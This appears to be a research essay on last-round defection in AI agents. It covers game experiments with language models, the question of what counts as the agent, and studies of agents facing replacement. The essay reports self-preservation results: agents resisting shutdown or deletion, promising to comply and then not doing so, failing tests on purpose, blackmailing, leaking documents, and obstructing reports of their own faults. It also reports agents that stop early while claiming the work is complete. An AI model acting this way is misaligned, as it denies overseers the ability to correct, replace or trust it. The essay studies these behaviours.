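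Disguising the game would directly test recall. The experimenter could present the same incentives as monthly deliveries of chair legs, with odd amounts of money and no mention of players or rounds. But a new description can itself change a model's behavior a great deal. Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the instructions of a bluffing game without changing its rules, and GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 percent to about 66 percent. Claude Haiku's rate stayed at about 59 percent under every wording. The new wording also made the range of permitted bluffs clearer, so the researchers do not know which change affected GPT-4o mini. An experimenter who disguises a prisoner's dilemma would need several disguises to avoid the same problem.

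A model may cooperate in round ten because it was trained to cooperate or because it does not understand how the last round changes the incentives. One test is to ask it, in a separate conversation, what a player who cared only about points would do in that round. If it answers correctly but still cooperates when it plays, it has understood the ending. The same model should also play ten rounds without knowing that the tenth is the last. Equal cooperation in round ten of both versions would mean that the ending had no effect on it. Affonso's figures for Opus 4.6 suggest this but cannot establish it.

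A model that defects only at the end may be reasoning correctly about a partner who copies its moves, so a test of backward induction needs a different opponent. The model could play a copy of itself, with both copies knowing the game's length and knowing that the other knows it. If it still defects only in the last round, it has taken only the first step of the argument, as most people do in laboratory experiments. Running the game at four, ten and a hundred rounds would also help, because backward induction leads to defection in every round whatever the length, while the value of cooperation changes with the number of rounds.

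### How far the older models are a guide

The newest models in these experiments were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all older than the leading models at the end of 2026. Several findings come from much older or smaller models. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and Teo's largest model is small enough to run on a researcher's own computer.

Affonso's comparison of model generations suggests that one generation's behaviour is a poor guide to the next's. Overall cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o mini to 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent in Gemini 3. Neighbouring versions also differed widely, with Gemini 3 Pro cooperating 56 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36 percent.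 A firm that has upgraded the model behind its purchasing agent since testing it therefore knows little about how the agent will treat a supplier whose contract is ending.

Newer models will probably change the findings about understanding more predictably than the findings about disposition. A Qwen model that ignores the words "This is the final round" shows a limitation of a kind that later models with room to reason have mostly overcome. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 all clearly recognized the last round, and it would be surprising if stronger successors did not. Whether a model that recognizes the last round then exploits it depends on choices its developer made in training, and Affonso's seven rows include both outcomes. Greater ability could make exploitation more or less likely, because it helps a model follow the backward argument further and also see, as the reasoning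 models did in the gossip experiment, when an open future makes cooperation worthwhile.

The games are also limited evidence of how AI agents would behave at work. In a ten-round matrix game, the model has two options, exact payoffs and nothing to do between moves. A purchasing agent, by contrast, may deal with a supplier for months through emails and invoices, and have to infer from a passing remark that the contract will not be renewed. It also acts for someone else, whose instructions may matter more than its own habits. None of the experiments involved telling a model that it would itself be switched off or replaced after the last round, which could give it a different reason to change its behaviour than losing a trading partner would.

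## AI agents told that their own deployment is ending

Suppose the furniture maker had stayed open and handed its purchasing to an AI agent. In October it tells the agent that a newer model will take over at the end of the year. The firm will still need chair legs in January, so the December order is the agent's last but not the firm's. Whether that gives the agent a reason to cheat the workshop depends on what we count as "the agent".

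### Which player faces the last round

A human buyer's body, memory and career all leave the firm on the same day. For an AI agent these can be separate, so there are several candidates for the player. It might be the running *instance*, a single process working through one conversation. It might be the *deployment*, meaning the model together with the instructions and stored records it uses to do one job for one firm. It might also be the model's *weights*, the file of numbers it learned in training, or the company that developed the model.

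| If the player is | Its last round comes | What it can still lose after the December order |
|---|---|---|
| the instance | when its conversation closes, perhaps long before December | nothing |
| the deployment | in December | nothing |
| the weights | when nobody runs a copy any more | the trust of other firms' suppliers |
| the developer | on no known date | sales of this model and later ones |

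The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, AI agents reach a last round whenever a conversation ends, which happens many times a day.

Lawyers also need to know how to count AI agents. *How to Count AIs* opens with an invented household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other models to speed up the internet connection. Together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

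*The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, argues that the answers game theory gives depend heavily on how one identifies the players. It suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence. A real fight is hard to start because the person controlling one hand knows too much about what the other will do. Two copies of one model on opposite sides of a contract may be in a similar position.

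If the player is the weights or the developer, the December order is much like any other. Suppose 1,000 other firms use the same model, and cheating the workshop carries a 1 percent chance that all their suppliers stop trusting the model. Each firm would then earn 1 a month instead of 3, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × 2 = 20 a month, compared with a one-time gain of 2. But the furniture maker receives the gain while the other firms bear the loss. A developer that sells to all of them therefore has good reason to prevent the cheating, but an agent that serves only the furniture maker does not. For the loss to occur, suppliers must also be able to tell which model they are dealing with, and must blame the model rather than its user's instructions.

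Training can affect which of these things a model treats as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, took five open models and trained versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues stating what "I" refers to. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments. Hao and Ho then asked each version whether it would approve shutting down its current deployment, deleting its weights and handing the work to a substitute:

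| What the model had learned to call "I" | Approved if an identical deployment took over | Approved if an unrelated model took over |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its family of models | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| The running instance | 11% | 5% |

A version that identified with its weights mostly accepted shutdown when the same weights would keep running elsewhere, and mostly refused when they would not. A version that identified with the running instance refused in both cases. So the same December end date could be an ending for one model and a minor event for another, depending on what each was trained to identify with. However, these results are multiple-choice answers to hypothetical questions about what a model would approve. Hao and Ho did not test whether a model that expects a copy of itself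 to keep running treats its trading partners any better.

### Three ways to respond to an end

An agent that learns it will be replaced might cheat the workshop in December because they will have no further dealings. It might instead try to prevent the replacement, perhaps by telling the firm that the new model is unreliable. Or it might stop work early without sending the December order.

The theory of unraveling predicts only cheating that occurs because nothing follows. Its backward argument takes the end date as given and concerns how a player will use the remaining rounds. An agent that fights its replacement is instead trying to get more rounds. An agent that stops early resembles a worker who slacks off while under notice, but it is responding to the end only if it would otherwise have kept working.

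No published experiment appears to have tested last-round defection directly in working agents. The closest is *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark that gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Agents took the shortcut in 5.1 percent of 1,680 runs. In one version of each task, the instructions described the job as critical, and in another they also said that the agent's own existence was at stake. Adding the threat to the agent's existence lowered the rate by 0.5 percentage points, or one run in 210. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 points.

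The benchmark result is weak evidence against last-round defection. The shortcuts helped to complete the assigned task, so an agent that had stopped caring about its job had no special reason to take them. The agent also had no partner whose future trust it needed to keep, so the warning could not remove that incentive to cooperate. Violations were so rare in both versions that the benchmark would have missed a modest effect.

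A direct test could give three groups of purchasing agents the same months of orders, telling one group that a newer model will replace it after December, another that the firm will close then, and the third nothing. An agent that acts purely for the firm should keep dealing honestly if only the agent is being replaced, because the firm still needs the workshop, but should become less reliable if the firm is closing. An agent that acts to preserve its own deployment should become less reliable in both cases. The experimenter should also watch the workshop, which may start cheating in November if it expects the outgoing agent to cheat in December.

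### Agents that try to prevent the end

There is far more evidence about resistance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SURVAIVAL*, tested 15 models from six developers in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated human left an agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or give up access to a system. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse such a step as self-preservation, whatever the reason, and checked the record of the agent's actions as well as what it wrote.

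Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of nearly 7,000 episodes, and in 70 percent of those the step the human needed never happened. The rate of self-preservation ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents usually did not refuse openly, and in 35 percent of the cases they promised to take the step and then did not.

Agents gave their own fate as the reason in 37 percent of the cases, the task in 30 percent and other people in 19 percent. A stated reason need not be the real one, but the effect of changing the scenario varied with the reason given. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases citing its own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent of all episodes, while cases citing the task stayed at 12 percent.

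Some of what counts as self-preservation has little to do with the agent's own survival. Agents obstructed a cost cut in 51 percent of episodes when it would remove the agent, and in 64 percent when it would remove an ordinary tool. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and erase its memory resisted in 10 percent of episodes, but in 54 percent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. A conscientious employee might well have hesitated too. The agent's own fate did matter in another comparison, where agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24 percent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 percent when the score had no such consequence.

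Zhang and colleagues wrote the main scenarios to push agents toward resistance, so the 26 percent figure is not an estimate of how often agents resist in ordinary use. The same caution applies to an earlier experiment they cite, in which Aengus Lynch and co-authors (2025) placed models in fictional companies. The threat of replacement alone led some models to act against their employer, in some cases by blackmail. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it stated that it was a test. A clash between the model's goal and the company's new direction was also enough to make models leak documents, so the threat of replacement was not the only trigger.

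According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence in fictional test scenarios, especially when its replacement would not share its values. This suggests that preserving its values mattered more than continuing the particular deployment. If its successor shared its aims, such an agent would not face a last round when its deployment ended.

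Agents resist much less when an interruption comes in the middle of ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and gave the agents a way to check that the requests were genuine. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, agents failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in sessions taken from real developers' work. The reasons agents gave most often were that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that the work was almost done. Non-compliance was lowest in all three sets when the request said that the task had been cancelled, as one would expect if agents resist in order to finish the task.

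When agents had no way to check stop requests, they generally refused them more often, and one model ignored almost half of them on one set of tasks. An agent that ignores a stop request may therefore be doubting who sent it. Some agents were also easy to stop with a forged request. Biyani and colleagues add that their tests show only how an agent responds to a request, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would count as fully compliant.

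### Agents that stop with time to spare

Many agents stop working before they have to. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed long software and research tasks in which an agent could submit work repeatedly and keep its best score. In one set of 665 runs, 66 percent ended because the agent decided to stop, typically after about a third of the time allowed. In a second set of 1,517 runs, 77 percent ended before the 20-hour deadline.

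Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score, which suggests a cause other than slacking. In the first set, 87 percent of the agents that stopped ended by claiming the work was complete. Only 3 percent mentioned the time, and an agent checked the clock in only about 10 percent of the runs. The agents could often have gained more, since comparable runs that kept going improved by another 5 to 7 points out of 100.

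An agent that does not keep track of time can hardly time its defection to the end of its deployment. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that play computer games and gave them neither a budget nor a clock. Agents that had not yet seen evidence of success stopped after reading and producing an amount of text that depended mostly on the model and hardly at all on the game. The typical amount was about thirteen times larger for one model than for another. Huang and Xiao checked 101 sessions for reasoning about absolute time and found it in only one, where the agent was not deciding whether to stop.

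Early stopping is probably a habit left by training, or a mistaken belief that the job is finished. To call it a response to a foreseen ending, we would need evidence that the stopping point moves with the deadline. Some agents speed up when they learn that their budget is nearly gone. Biyani and colleagues told agents that they had used 95 percent of their allowance and must stop at once, and Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

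### Records that outlast the agent

If the problem is that an agent faces no consequences after its deployment ends in December, one remedy is to tie its conduct to something that outlasts the deployment. Several projects try to do this with public registries, where each AI agent has a permanent entry and customers can rate it. One such system has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

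A track record deters cheating only if the agent, or whoever controls it, cannot start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that chooses each period between honest work and cashing in its reputation. In the model, a good reputation encourages honesty because it brings in future business, but it also increases the temptation to cheat because it puts more of other people's money within reach.

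Take an agent that handles 1,000 a month for its customers, earns a fee of 5 percent and could steal half. Cheating brings 500, less the fee of 50 that honest work would have earned. If a new identity costs another 50, the immediate gain is 400. Suppose the new identity would lose 300 in fees while it rebuilt its reputation. The agent then does better to cheat, unless it has to lodge a stake that it forfeits:

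| Agent's position | Immediate gain from cheating | Later fees lost |
|---|---|---|
| Will restart under a new name, no stake | 400 | 300 |
| Will restart under a new name, stake of 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Will retire this month anyway, stake of 200 | 250 | 0 |
| Will retire this month anyway, stake of 450 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows cover the case where the ending is foreseen. An agent that is leaving anyway has no future fees to lose and no need to buy a new name, so its record no longer restrains it, and the stake alone has to cover everything it could gain by cheating. The stake then works like an ordinary bond, which is expensive. Gatta and colleagues point out that tying up money also makes honest work less profitable.

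Existing records are also easy to distort. *AgentValve* reports that a single top rating is enough to lift the typical rated agent above a score of 90, a plausible threshold for trust. In the registries that *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined, all the ratings came from 21,872 addresses, only 7 percent of the number of addresses that had registered agents. A registry entry showed that somebody had created an identity but gave no evidence that the identity had a separate operator.

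*How to Count AIs* proposes a sturdier identity, the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would have its own property and contracts, and could be held liable in court. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate, so a supplier could trace a bad order to the company and its owners, whichever copy of the AI placed it. The AI systems in control would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, since anyone else might spend the money differently. An outgoing model could leave the company's assets to a successor with the same goals, and cheating in its last month would put those assets at risk.

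This works only if the outgoing model cares about what happens after it is gone. Otherwise it has no more reason to care about the company's assets than a retiring clerk has to care about the employer. Owners can still be penalized, and for most purposes their liability may be enough. The furniture maker would be liable for its agent's December order just as it would for a human buyer's, so it would have good reason to check that order before switching the agent off.

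### What developers promise retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their development and use when it retires them, and to record any preferences they express about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. One reason was safety, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Its other reasons were the wishes of users, the needs of researchers and, most speculatively, the welfare of the models.

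Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and gave it a newsletter because it had asked for a place to share its reflections. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company is not committing to similar steps for every model.

Keeping a model's weights makes ending its deployment more like storage than deletion, and the scenarios of Zhang and colleagues give some reason to expect this to reduce resistance. Their agents blocked deletion in 24 percent of episodes and restriction in 12 percent. But keeping the weights would not help with agents that resist in order to finish a task, or with a model that identifies with its running instance. For task-driven resistance, Zhang and colleagues suggest clear priorities and a working fallback, so that the agent has less reason to think the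 work will fail without it.

A model must also believe Anthropic's promise, which it cannot enforce. Part of Anthropic's incentive to keep the promise is that later models may learn from their training data how it treated earlier ones, much as young workers see how their employer treats its pensioners. That incentive would disappear if the company were about to close, which is also when the promise would end.

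Even a fully credible promise to preserve a model's weights does little to prevent last-round defection. Anthropic keeps the weights however the model behaved, so a model that cheats a supplier on its last day loses nothing, just as an employee with guaranteed severance pay keeps it despite misconduct. A developer could make preservation depend on a clean record, but that would give models a reason to hide their mistakes. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents already obstructed requests to report their own faults more often than any other request except those to give up access or computing power.
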